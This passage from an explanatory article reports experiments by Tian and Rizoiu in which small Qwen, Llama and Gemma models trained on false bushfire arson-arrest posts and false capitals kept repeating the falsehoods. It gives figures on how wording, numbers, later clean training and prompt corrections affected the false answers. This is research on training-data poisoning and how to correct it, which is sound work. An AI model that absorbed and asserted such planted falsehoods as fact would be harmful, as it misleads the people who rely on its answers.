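The false claims so far were invented, but Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on text in which 100 passages from these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens, and trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text.

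The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the original number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching for 183 would have missed more than half of them. The number of answers asserting arrests also varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 out of 12.

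To separate the story from the number, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that changed one at a time:

| Passages used in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The model learned the false story from the wording alone, even when the correct number appeared beside it. Each row is based on only 12 answers, but the wording had this effect in all three training runs.

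A model this small seems to have trouble retaining exact numbers, whether they are true or false. The models trained on corrected posts often changed 24 charges to 14, and they gave a wrong number of charges about as often as the models trained on the false posts.

Decisions based on the models' replies didn't become more accurate when the models repeated the false number less often. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure exceeds neither. As training continued, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96 because many of the replies became 133. Models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong decisions, so the false posts account for only part of the errors.

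### Can further training undo the damage?

Further training on clean text about other subjects did not correct the false answers. After 2,048 more steps on text that left out the affected countries, one set of models began its answers with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. The theory of noisy labels would predict no correction, since such text contains no competing answers about the capitals.

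Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B models had first trained on data in which false statements replaced all the true ones. After correction, they preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons, but they found it in only 10.8% of games, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on the false statements found it in 88.4% of games after the same correction.

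The corrected models rarely repeated the falsehood, choosing the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, but they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. Before correction, they had scored between 81% and 94%. They seem to have lost the ability to answer this type of question during the correction. Tian and Rizoiu don't establish why this happened only to models that had earlier been trained on false information.

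The result may not apply widely. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web, game accuracy after correction fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the comparison with models trained only on true statements gave mixed results. In Llama and Gemma, correction made decisions worse even in models that had never seen the false statements, so the experiments don't show that misinformation caused the loss.

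Putting the facts in the prompt was more reliable in the bushfire case. When Tian and Rizoiu explained in the prompt how charges differ from other legal action, the claim about arson arrests disappeared from all 12 answers by models trained on the false posts. Three still gave the wrong number of charges.
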